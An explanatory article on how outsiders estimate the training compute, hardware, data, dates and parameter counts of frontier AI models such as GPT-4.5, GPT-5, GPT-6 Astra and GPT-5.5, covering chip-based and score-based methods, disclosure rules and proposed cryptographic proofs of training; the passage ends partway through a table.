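# Verifying from outside evidence how and when a frontier AI model was trained

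## What it means to check how a model was trained

Training verification means trying to establish, from outside the company that built an AI model, how the company trained it: how much computing it used, on which chips, starting from which earlier model, on what data, and when. The leading developers publish few of these facts. Researchers use them to follow the pace of the field. Regulators need them because some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Arms control specialists study verification because states that agreed to limit AI development would want to know whether the others were complying.

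GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a typical case. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, lists dozens of test scores and a price of $10 for every million tokens the model reads and $50 for every million it writes. A token is the unit of text a model works in, about three quarters of an English word. The "Model Data and Training" section of the safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), contains one sentence on data, a paragraph on reasoning that would fit most of the company's recent models, and a note about comparing scores. OpenAI also told journalists that this was its largest training run ever and that it used more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It did not say how long those chips ran,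 when they started or how many operations they performed.

### From random numbers to a released model

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. Training is the computation that sets the weights. One such computation is called a training run, and the final run is the one that produced the released model.

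Developers run many experiments before the final training run, and the experiments can cost more than the run itself. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, counts only the final run when it writes about training compute. Epoch judged that GPT-5's final run used less compute than the older GPT-4.5's, but that GPT-5 probably used more with experiments included. It expected the experiments to use more compute because OpenAI's projected yearly spending on research compute had grown from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

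The final run begins with pretraining, which starts from random weights. The training program feeds the model text, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual token, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens on thousands of synchronized chips, usually for weeks or months. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently and has learned many facts but makes a poor assistant.

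Everything after that is post-training. The developer trains the base model further on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program strengthens whatever led to high scores. OpenAI credits this step with teaching its models to work through a long chain of reasoning before they reply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives the same order, with pretraining followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning", but no durations or amounts for either.

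During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). If a chip fails, the run can restart from the last checkpoint instead of from the beginning. Staff can also use a checkpoint to test the partly trained model while the run continues.

Training runs and products do not match one to one. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights and differ only in Anthropic's safeguards. A developer can also post-train one base model several times and sell the results under different names. A new product name is therefore weak evidence of new pretraining.

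### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual report, scored the large AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The average was 40, according to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI research institute. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about, and Stanford (2025) added that many of the opaque areas had stayed opaque for three years. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, so companies can disclose these things if they want to. However, IBM does not compete to build the most capable model and arguably has less to give away.

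EU law requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of the content it trained on, using an official template, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The template mainly serves copyright holders and has no field for chips or computing. Companies report how much text they used only by ticking one of three boxes, the highest of which is "More than 10 trillion tokens". OpenAI ticked that box in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), as did Anthropic in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI also stated that its answers on training data cover Astra and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so it may not publish new summaries for later versions. For *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, searched for these summaries and found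 80, many of them vague or incomplete. It also listed 46 models for which it could find none.

### Five questions

Asking how and when a model was trained involves several questions, and an outsider may be able to answer one well without being able to answer another at all.

One thing to check is how much compute the training run used, meaning its total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). If the developer publishes the total, an outsider can use that figure. Otherwise the outsider has to estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran, the size of the model and its data, the money spent, or the model's test scores compared with those of models whose compute is known. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, covers all of these except money. It counts pretraining and any earlier base model that went into the new one, and records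 fine-tuning in a separate column. Two people can honestly give different totals for the same model if they follow different rules about what to include. For GPT-6 Astra, the missing figure is how long the chips ran, which matters because a hundred thousand chips do three times as much computation in ninety days as in thirty.

Evidence of the hardware used to train a model often comes from other companies. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72", which gives the chip generation and a rough number. Such statements are easily misreported. PC Gamer gave the figure as 100,000 GPUs in its headline and 100,000 server racks in its article, a 72-fold difference because each rack of that type holds 72 GPUs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resolved the ambiguity by referring to the company's first run on more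 than 100,000 GPUs. Other evidence includes building permits, electricity supply, satellite images of data centres and companies' financial filings. Developers' own disclosures can give little detail. In 2025, under "Software and Hardware Used in Development" for its Claude 4 models, Anthropic named Amazon and Google as its cloud suppliers but gave no chip type or count.

**Which earlier model does it come from?** A new model can descend from an old one in two ways. The developer can continue training the old model's weights, or it can train the new model (the student) on the outputs of the old one (the teacher), which is called distillation. Distillation leaves no shared weights to find, and a company can distill a competitor's model by asking it many questions and training on the answers. OpenAI addressed both possibilities for Astra, writing that the model is not "a modification or a fine-tune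 of a prior model" and that some of its training data came from GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4.

Anthropic's answers for Claude Opus 5 are harder to interpret. In the summary, Anthropic wrote "Not applicable" under "Model dependencies", but its *System Card* (2026) calls Opus 5 an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8. An upgrade could mean a new base model or more post-training on the old one, so outsiders turn to indirect signs such as shared habits and shared gaps in knowledge. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists training data through January 2026 for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which is consistent with either a common base model or separate training runs on the same collection of text.

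**On which data?** Besides the EU summaries, outsiders can use records of visits by crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training. OpenAI publishes the names and network addresses of its crawler, so website owners can look for them in their logs. A visit shows that OpenAI fetched a page, but not that the page survived filtering and was used to train the model. To check that, an outsider has to test whether the model can recite the text or answer questions that only the text would help with.

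**Between which dates was the model trained?** The usual evidence is the knowledge cutoff, the latest date that a model's training data covers, which the developer may state or outsiders may measure from the model's answers. A stated cutoff can be imprecise. Anthropic described the March 2025 cutoff of its Claude 4 models as the point up to which their knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", so their training data may include some later material. For Astra, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and compares models, lists a cutoff of April 2026. OpenAI states in the training summary that its crawler collected data until about May and that the newest data of any kind dates from 6 August, four weeks before release. The spring material may have gone into pretraining and the August material into post-training, but OpenAI does not say which data it used at each stage. A cutoff is also weak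 evidence of when a run began, since developers can add newer data after the start.

### Who is asking, and how sure they need to be

A researcher who tracks trends can tolerate large errors in a few estimates, because training compute has grown so fast that they barely change the trend. Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they may be. With 90% confidence, the true value should lie within a factor of 3 either way for the best grade, 10 for the middle one and 31 for the worst. GPT-4 got the worst grade because its estimate rests on second-hand reports of its chips and training time, so the top of its range is nearly a thousand times the bottom. By comparison, Epoch's worked examples put a translation model from 2017 at about 7 quintillion operations (a 7 with 18 zeros) and an image model from 2020 at about 8 sextillion (an 8 with 21 zeros), more than a thousand times as many in three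 years.

A regulator has to decide whether a particular model falls above or below a legal threshold. Suppose a law covers models above some amount of compute, as the EU's AI Act does for its strictest duties, and an outside estimate is twice that amount. Even if the estimate has Epoch's best grade, the true figure could be anywhere from two thirds of the threshold to six times the threshold, so the estimate doesn't settle whether the law covers the model. The company may also contest the finding, and the regulator then has to defend it step by step. But a regulator, unlike a researcher, has the legal power to demand records and to punish a company for false ones. An outside estimate can still give it a reason to start an inquiry.

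Verification is hardest when a state wants to check a rival. It cannot fine the rival, which may have every reason to cheat, since the side that holds back alone could fall behind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls for methods that work "even against states determined to conceal non-compliance". The checking state has to confirm both that the rival's reported training runs happened as reported and that the rival has no undeclared compute, meaning unreported AI chips that it could use for a secret run. The paper treats satellite images and open sources, on which much of the public research relies, only as supplements to stronger methods. The rival also has secrets to protect, and no government will hand over the weights of its best model for an adversary to inspect.

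### Inference and proof

An outsider can use all the traces above to infer how a model was probably trained. This inference needs no one's permission, so it works even if the company refuses to talk or released the model years ago. But the developer controls many of the traces and can change them for ordinary commercial reasons or to mislead. For example, a price can fall because the model is small or because the company wants customers.

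A proof needs the developer's help. The prover makes a claim about training, and the verifier checks it. For example, Anna, the prover, says that she wrote a novel by herself over the past year, and Ben, the verifier, doubts it. At the end of every month, Anna saved a copy of the draft, ran it through a hash function, which is a public recipe that turns any file into a short code, and printed the code in the local newspaper. If she changes one comma in a draft, its code changes completely, and nobody can recover the text from the code. To check her claim, Ben picks two months, say March and April, and Anna hands over those drafts. He computes their codes and compares them with the ones in the old newspapers, then reads the drafts to see whether a month of writing could lead from one to the other.

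Anna is the prover, Ben is the verifier, and the monthly drafts are her checkpoints. The printed codes are commitments, which fix the contents of a file without revealing them. The March code shows that the March draft existed in March and that Anna has not altered it since. It doesn't show that she wrote the draft, because she might have bought it, so Ben still has to read the drafts themselves. Anna did not know which months he would choose, so to cheat she would have had to prepare a convincing draft for every month.

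The AI equivalent of Anna's drafts is a training transcript, a record of the data, code, settings and checkpoints that lets someone else replay the run. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed that developers disclose this transcript to an auditor. In their view, customers and regulators were relying on reputation, trusting that a well-known company would not lie about its data. The auditor sees the whole transcript and must keep it secret. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an arrangement for developers who would not accept that. The check runs on a computer cluster that both sides have inspected and that has no outside connection or lasting storage, so the verifier learns the result without ever holding the weights.

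Cryptographers want to replace the inspected room with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of convincing the verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one such scheme, ZkAudit, whose steps follow an order similar to Anna's. The developer first commits to its dataset and finished weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later ask further questions about the committed files.

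All of this requires the developer to act before the run begins, or at least while it is going on. Anna could not have started in December to print codes for drafts she had thrown away in spring, and a developer that kept no record of the order of its data has little to replay. A transcript also covers only the run that the prover chooses to present. If there was a second run on chips the verifier doesn't know about, the verifier will get no transcript of it and has to go back to looking for traces.

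## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5: estimating training compute from chips, time and cost

Without a transcript, an outsider has to estimate a training run's compute from what the developer, its suppliers or leaked documents have revealed. OpenAI has published no total for GPT-4, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, so every figure for these models is an estimate of this kind. The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are uncertain. The easiest way to see how much this affects the estimate is to do the calculation first for a model whose developer published the inputs.

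### Two formulas

An outsider who knows something about the hardware can use this one:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Time is in seconds. Peak speed is the most operations per second that one chip can perform, according to its manufacturer. Utilisation is the share of that peak the run achieved. Sources often combine the number of chips and the time into a single figure in chip-hours. For example, 100 chips running for 10 hours make 1,000 chip-hours.

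Peak speed depends on the number format, because a chip works faster on less precise numbers. Nvidia lists the H100, its standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format and 1,979 trillion in an 8-bit one. If an outsider assumes 16 bits and the developer used 8, this alone can put the estimate off by a factor of two.

Utilisation never gets near 100%, because a chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30% to 50%. When nobody has reported a run's utilisation, Epoch AI uses a value from comparable models of the same period.

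The other formula ignores the chips and counts the work:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Working backwards through the same calculation to find how to adjust each parameter takes about twice as many, so four more. If the developer goes through the data twice, every token counts twice.

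A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters to process each token, and only those active parameters belong in the formula. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, 250 billion of them active, using the total would overstate the compute eightfold.

Epoch AI's guide recommends counting operations where possible, because the hardware formula usually requires a guess about utilisation. This is rarely possible for closed models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish parameter or token counts, and outsiders can only roughly infer a model's size from its answers. Chips are harder to hide because they are sold by suppliers and housed in large buildings.

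### A check on Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published the inputs to both formulas for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024 with downloadable weights. All 405 billion of the model's parameters are active on every token. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to the engineer Glenn Lockwood's summary, *Llama 3.1*. Training therefore took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

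Meta's model card gives 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours, which would produce 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations at the chip's peak 16-bit speed. Dividing the model's training operation count by this figure gives a utilisation of about 35%.

The 35% is calculated by assuming that the count is right, so it is partly circular as a test. In a fairer test, an outsider who knew only the GPU-hours and assumed 30% to 50% would have estimated between 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 5.5 × 10²⁵. That range includes the right answer and spans a factor of only 1.7, so the hardware formula works well if the chip-hours are correct.

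The same model card lists 39.3 million GPU-hours for the whole family of three model sizes, and using that number by mistake would imply that Meta's chips ran at 27% of peak. Meta reported about 40% for the main phase of training on 16,384 chips, presumably because the model card's total includes slower stretches. The factor of 6 in the formula is also approximate. NVIDIA lists 2.17 × 10¹⁶ operations for a single training example of 8,192 tokens, which is 9% more per token than the formula predicts. Most of the difference comes from comparing tokens with one another, which the formula leaves out. An error of 9% is too small to matter when estimating a closed model's training compute.

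The count also covers only pretraining, not the post-training that Meta describes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Leaving out post-training makes a large difference for GPT-5, but it made little difference for models of Llama 3's generation, where post-training typically added about 1%.

### Working backwards from test scores

Sometimes an outsider knows neither the chips nor the tokens used to train a model, but its test scores are public. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so the scores are some evidence of how much compute was used.

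Epoch AI estimates a model's unknown training compute from its test scores. It collects scores on many tests for other models whose training compute is known, and for each test it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, which flattens as scores approach full marks. It then finds the amount of compute at which each curve reaches the model's score on that test. Each test gives one estimate, and Epoch AI takes the median.

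To test the method, the group removed models with known compute from the data one at a time and estimated each as if its compute were secret. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Llama 3.1 405B was estimated at 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10²⁵, a smaller error than average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, was 4.6 times too high.

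The error on DeepSeek-V2 shows why this is the weakest of the three methods. It estimates compute from a model's performance by assuming that the developer needed about as much compute as others did to reach that level. A developer with better data or training methods needs less. Because training methods improve every year, a curve fitted to older models will tend to overstate the compute of newer ones. Epoch AI tried to limit this problem by fitting the curve only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and it chose not to apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models Epoch was estimating. It also left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computing while they answer and so score higher than their training compute alone would predict.

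The curve is flat at the top, so where most good models score about 90%, one more point can correspond to a huge difference in compute. A developer can also raise a score by training on questions like those in the test, or deliberately hold it down, so the method is close to useless against a state that wants to conceal a run.

In at least one case, a developer's remark supports such an estimate. Epoch AI estimated from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's test scores that its training took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said that the model cost "a few $10M's to train". At 40% utilisation and $2 an hour, that much compute on H100s would cost about $50 million, which is consistent with his remark, but so is the cost of half as much compute.

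### From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5

The hardware figures for GPT-4 come from a leak. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100s, Nvidia's generation of chips before the H100, for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at about 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit format, so the cluster could have done between 6.1 × 10²⁵ and 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations at full speed. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ implies a utilisation of 31% to 35%, almost the same as Meta's.

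If the leak is accurate, the estimate is very unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of two, so the main uncertainty is whether the leak is accurate. As one cross-check, the start-up Inflection said that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI assumes that this model took at least the 1.0 × 10²⁵ that Inflection had reported for the weaker Inflection-2, which would mean GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10²⁵, about a fifth more than the leak-based estimate. But Inflection had no access to OpenAI's records and was presumably relying on somebody's estimate too.

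There was no comparable leak for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, so Epoch AI estimated a range for each input, putting a 10% chance on the true value being below the range and a 10% chance on it being above. It based the cluster size on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and on a third party's estimate. It judged that the run "likely began in May, ended in September" of 2024. For the price, it used the general market rate of about $2 per H100-hour.

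Epoch AI multiplied these ranges to estimate the cost in dollars, but not the training compute. The last two rows of the table estimate compute in FLOP from the same inputs, using the 16-bit peak speed and the usual range for utilisation.

| | Low end | High end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 165 |
| Chip-hours | 86 million | 396 million |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3 |
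| Cost of the run | $130 million | $1.2 billion |
| Utilisation | 30% | 50% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 9.2 × 10²⁵ | 7.0 × 10²⁶ |

The range for each input is modest, but the ranges multiply. The high cluster size is 2.5 times the low one and the high duration is 1.8 times the low one, so the high estimate of chip-hours is 4.6 times the low one. Including utilisation widens the range for compute to 7.6-fold, and including the price widens the range for cost to ninefold.

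This overstates the uncertainty somewhat, because the inputs are unlikely to all be at their low ends at once. If the errors in cluster size and duration are independent, the equivalent 80% range for chip-hours spans a factor of about three instead of 4.6. The range would be narrower still if a larger cluster meant a shorter training run, which seems plausible.

Later evidence makes the high end of the range for GPT-4.5, a run on 100,000 H100s, look doubtful, though OpenAI may still have used that many. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses OpenAI's disclosures of how much electrical power its computing used at the end of each year to estimate that the company had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024. If the fleet grew steadily, it stood at around 200,000 in the middle of 2024, when the run was probably under way, so a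 run on 100,000 H100s would have taken up half of it. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that using about half of the company's GPUs for three months on a single, larger run in 2025 "would be pretty irresponsible", since the company also needs chips for its users and experiments.

Epoch AI's list of the largest models, which used test scores to estimate GPT-4.5's training compute, puts it at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is below the low end of the hardware estimates in the table and about a quarter of the middle one. The hardware figure is more trustworthy, in part because the test-score method underestimates compute when a company uses a lot of it and gets a mediocre model, and GPT-4.5 was widely seen as a disappointment. According to You, OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

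### What the confidence grades mean

Epoch AI grades its estimates by how much the estimator had to assume. A "Confident" estimate allows for an error of 3 times either way. It applies when the developer reported the figure, or when the only missing input is utilisation, because the difference between 30% and 50% is small. A "Likely" estimate allows for an error of 10 times and covers more ambiguous cases. For example, MedBERT's developers said that they trained the medical language model for a week on one chip, but not in which number format, which could change the answer fourfold. A "Speculative" estimate allows for an error of 31 times and rests almost entirely on credible ranges for inputs nobody reported.

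Each grade reflects whichever is most uncertain among the compute, the parameter count and the dataset size. A model could therefore have a good compute estimate and a poor grade because nobody knows how much text it was trained on. The group's pages also sometimes disagree. The guide uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate, while the list of the largest models labels it "Low-precision", one grade better.

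The GPT-4.5 estimate deserves less than the best grade, although its range in the table narrowly qualifies because both ends are less than a factor of 3 from the middle. The ranges for cluster size and duration are themselves judgements, and the true values could be well outside them if OpenAI trained partly somewhere other than Arizona.

### Why GPT-5 probably took less

GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Each earlier generation of GPT had used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 broke the pattern and "very likely" used less than GPT-4.5.

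The argument is mostly about OpenAI's incentives. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then researchers found the reinforcement learning techniques behind reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

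This explains why OpenAI could have used less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to a model as big as GPT-4.5 and get a better one. Epoch AI argues that the company lacked the time. Post-training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model because it takes longer to work through each practice task. It also needs carefully designed tasks, which take time to collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. So, on this account, OpenAI took a smaller model and post-trained it as much as it could before the release. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but Epoch AI doubts that this mattered much, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a small one.

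The numbers behind this conclusion are uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5 is about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It assumes that post-training took between 10% and 200% as much compute as pretraining, which makes the total 1.1 to 3 times the pretraining compute. If GPT-5's pretraining was on the scale of GPT-4o's, which Epoch AI puts between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total lies between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of that range is below the low end of the estimate for GPT-4.5, but the top overlaps with it.

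Very little of this comes from OpenAI's statements about GPT-5's training. The release date and the strength of the competition are publicly documented. OpenAI's spending figures come from press reports of its finances. The tenfold saving is an inference from limited data and, as Epoch AI acknowledges, varies with the benchmark. The size of the model, the length of its pretraining and the share of post-training are informed guesses.

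The conclusion also depends on which estimate for GPT-4.5 is used. GPT-5 took about a fifth as much compute as the hardware estimate, whose midpoint is about 2.6 × 10²⁶, but roughly the same amount as the test-score estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵. So the claim that GPT-5 used less rests largely on satellite images of one site in Arizona and a guess at how long the chips there ran.

A small model can still take a lot of compute to train. The counting formula gives 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well inside GPT-4.5's range, for a model with 250 billion active parameters trained on 300 trillion tokens. That is about 19 times as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, which is unlikely but possible, since a developer can repeat its data or add text written by other models. Transformer also reports that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, but its source is Epoch AI, so the report isn't independent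 confirmation.

On balance Epoch AI is probably right about the direction. A reader should put much less weight on the size of the gap.

### What counts as training compute

Experiments are the largest part of GPT-5's total that some counting rules would include and others would leave out. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024. GPT-4.5's final run, at $130 million to $1.2 billion, would be between 3% and 24% of that. The $5 billion figure is uncertain because it relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, with the last quarter projected, and on a guess that the company spreads its research costs over two years. Still, most of the money clearly went to something other than final runs. A treaty that limited only the final run would leave most of a developer's computing unregulated, and the developer could shift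 work out of the final run to avoid the limit.

Post-training used to take too little compute to matter much in these estimates. It may now take twice as much as pretraining, so the total in a database that records it in a separate column, as Epoch AI's does for fine-tuning, can leave out most of the compute. Post-training compute is also harder to estimate. During reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task, which takes about two operations per active parameter for every token, and then trains on some of them, which takes about six more. An outsider would need to know how many attempts the model made, how long they were and how many the developer discarded, and the big companies publish none of these numbers.

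Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote training data for it. Suppose the large model took 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the small one 5 × 10²⁵. Counting both would make the small model's total nine times higher. Amodei evidently thought this mattered, because he added that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model". OpenAI has disclosed that some of GPT-6 Astra's training data came from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so under the broadest rule Astra's total would include the training of those three models as well.

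### GPT-6 Astra and the missing number

Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more compute to train than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was about to have many more chips and post-training was growing so fast that it would soon require substantial compute. Epoch AI does not seem to have published an estimate for GPT-6 since then. Its *Our latest work* lists ten publications from 4 November to 3 December 2026, on subjects such as chip sales, company spending and data centres, and none is about the training compute of GPT-6 or its rivals. In earlier work, Epoch AI extrapolated that about 30 models would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, after xAI's Grok-3 became the first in February 2025. That projection counts only models whose compute somebody can estimate.

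The chip count for Astra comes from OpenAI and from Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that OpenAI has another 400,000 GPUs on the way. A Blackwell chip can do at most about 2.5 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would do 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations a day, enough to match GPT-4's training compute in two and a half days. They would need a month to reach the middle of the range for GPT-4.5 and nearly three months to pass the top of it. So the forecast was very probably right if OpenAI ran the chips all summer, but may have been wrong if it used the full cluster for only two weeks.

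Even if the training duration were known, the compute estimate would still be uncertain, because neither OpenAI nor Huang has said which stage of training the 100,000 chips were used for. OpenAI describes Astra as the product of "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Reinforcement learning involves a lot of generating text and waiting for graders, so the 30% to 50% range, which comes from large distributed training runs, may be too high for it.

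An outsider can calculate an upper limit on training compute with more confidence than the actual amount. The limit assumes 100% utilisation. For 100,000 Blackwell chips running for 30 days, it is about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 16-bit format, or roughly twice that in 8-bit. A rival state may find this limit more useful than any central estimate because it doesn't depend on the developer's honesty about its efficiency, its data or the size of its model, though it does depend on having found all the chips.

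## GPT-5.5: estimating a closed model's size from its answers

The formula that counts operations requires the number of active parameters in a model, which OpenAI doesn't publish. In April 2026 Bojie Li, the chief scientist of an AI assistant start-up, proposed estimating a model's size by asking it questions about obscure facts. His most widely shared estimate was that GPT-5.5, then a new OpenAI model, has about 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan reran the calculation with two corrections and got about 1.5 trillion. Li agreed that the method could not yet give reliable figures, and later published a revised version that estimates 4.7 trillion.

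### Facts that a model has to store

A model that has learned to add doesn't need to store the sum of every pair of numbers. But it can recall the founding year of a provincial college only if it has stored that year, because it can't work the year out from anything else it knows. Each parameter can hold only a few bits of information, so the number of such facts a model can recall sets a minimum on how many parameters it has.

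No one can test a model on every fact it contains, and published estimates of how much information a parameter stores range from 1.4 to 3.6 bits. Li avoided both problems by asking a sample of questions and comparing the closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameter counts are known.

The public repository for *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP)* (2026), from the start-up Pine AI, contains 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. Tier 1 includes questions like the capital of Portugal. A tier 4 question asks when National Pingtung University of Education opened, and a tier 7 question asks which country contains Tadekho Hill (Canada). GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, nearly all easy, because a model can't write questions about facts it doesn't know. Another 557 come from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A further 345 ask for a computer scientist's research area and a paper, institution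 or co-author, because a model could guess the answer if asked only for the area. Li added the other 97 by hand.

Li set each question's difficulty using six "landmark" models of increasing size. The smallest has half a billion parameters, the fifth (Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model) has about a trillion, and the last is Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question goes in the tier of the smallest landmark that answers it correctly, and tier 7 holds the questions that all six got wrong. Li threw out about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark got them right and a larger one got them wrong, which usually means the question is ambiguous.

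### From a score to a size

In the original version, a correct answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. Li averaged the points within each tier and then averaged the seven tiers to get a score A. Among 89 open-weight models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the scores lay close to a straight line:

A = 0.147 × log₁₀(N) + 0.132

N is the number of parameters in billions, so a model with ten times as many parameters scores about 15 percentage points higher. The fit had an R² of 0.917, which means that size accounted for about 92% of the variation in scores. For a closed model, Li knew the score and wanted the size, so he turned the formula around:

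N = 10^((A − 0.132) / 0.147)

A score of 72% corresponds to an estimate of 10 trillion parameters. GPT-5.5 scored just under 72% when it could reason before answering, which gave the estimate of 9.7 trillion. Without reasoning, the estimate was 8.8 trillion.

The inverted formula is very sensitive. One more percentage point adds 17% to the estimated size, and ten more points multiply it almost fivefold.

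### The scoring floor

Li wrote that a tier's average could go below zero if a model gave enough wrong answers, but Sturgeon and Chan found that the code replaced every negative average with zero.

The floor raised small models' scores the most because they bluff the most. Models with under a billion parameters scored about 5% with the floor and −39% without it, while models with over 500 billion scored 57% and 51%. This flattened the line relating score to size, so a high score corresponds to a much larger model. Ten extra points multiply the estimated size by 4.8 with the floor and by 2.3 without it.

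Sturgeon and Chan also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong, most of them hard ones. In a quarter of the questions about computer scientists, at least two reasonably well-cited researchers shared the name. One question asks which country Cape Simpson is in and accepts only Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson. The answer key listed Dan Suciu under programming languages, although Suciu's most cited work is on databases, so a model that answered "databases" lost a point.

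With both problems fixed, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. Sturgeon and Chan took the drop as evidence that the method depends too much on choices like the floor, and did not offer 1.5 trillion as the model's real size.

The same comparison for models of known size, in billions of parameters, doesn't settle which version is better:

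| Model | Actual size | Li's first estimate | After both corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 235B | 235 | 113 | 145 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 589 | 564 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 424 | 760 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,040 | 3,121 | 680 |
| GPT-5.5 | undisclosed | 9,659 | 1,458 |

The corrections make the estimate for Kimi K2.5 much better and the one for DeepSeek-V3 slightly worse. Across all 89 models, removing the floor cut R² from 0.917 to 0.815. A defender of the original could therefore say that every scoring rule is arbitrary and that the one with the floor at least predicts known sizes better. So the case against the floor has to depend on its effect on the models at the top, whose sizes outsiders can't check.

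### Twelve versions of the answer

Li replied that an AI agent and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had generated the paper, code, questions and website in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed them. He then listed what the method gives under twelve combinations of settings. They vary the penalty for a wrong answer, the floor, and whether the line uses all the open-weight models or only the mixture-of-experts ones. The floor makes no difference when there is no penalty, so the twelve combinations give ten different results for GPT-5.5:

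| Penalty | Floor | All open models: R² | GPT-5.5 | Mixture-of-experts only: R² | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | no effect | 0.908 | 7.6T | 0.673 | 10.4T |
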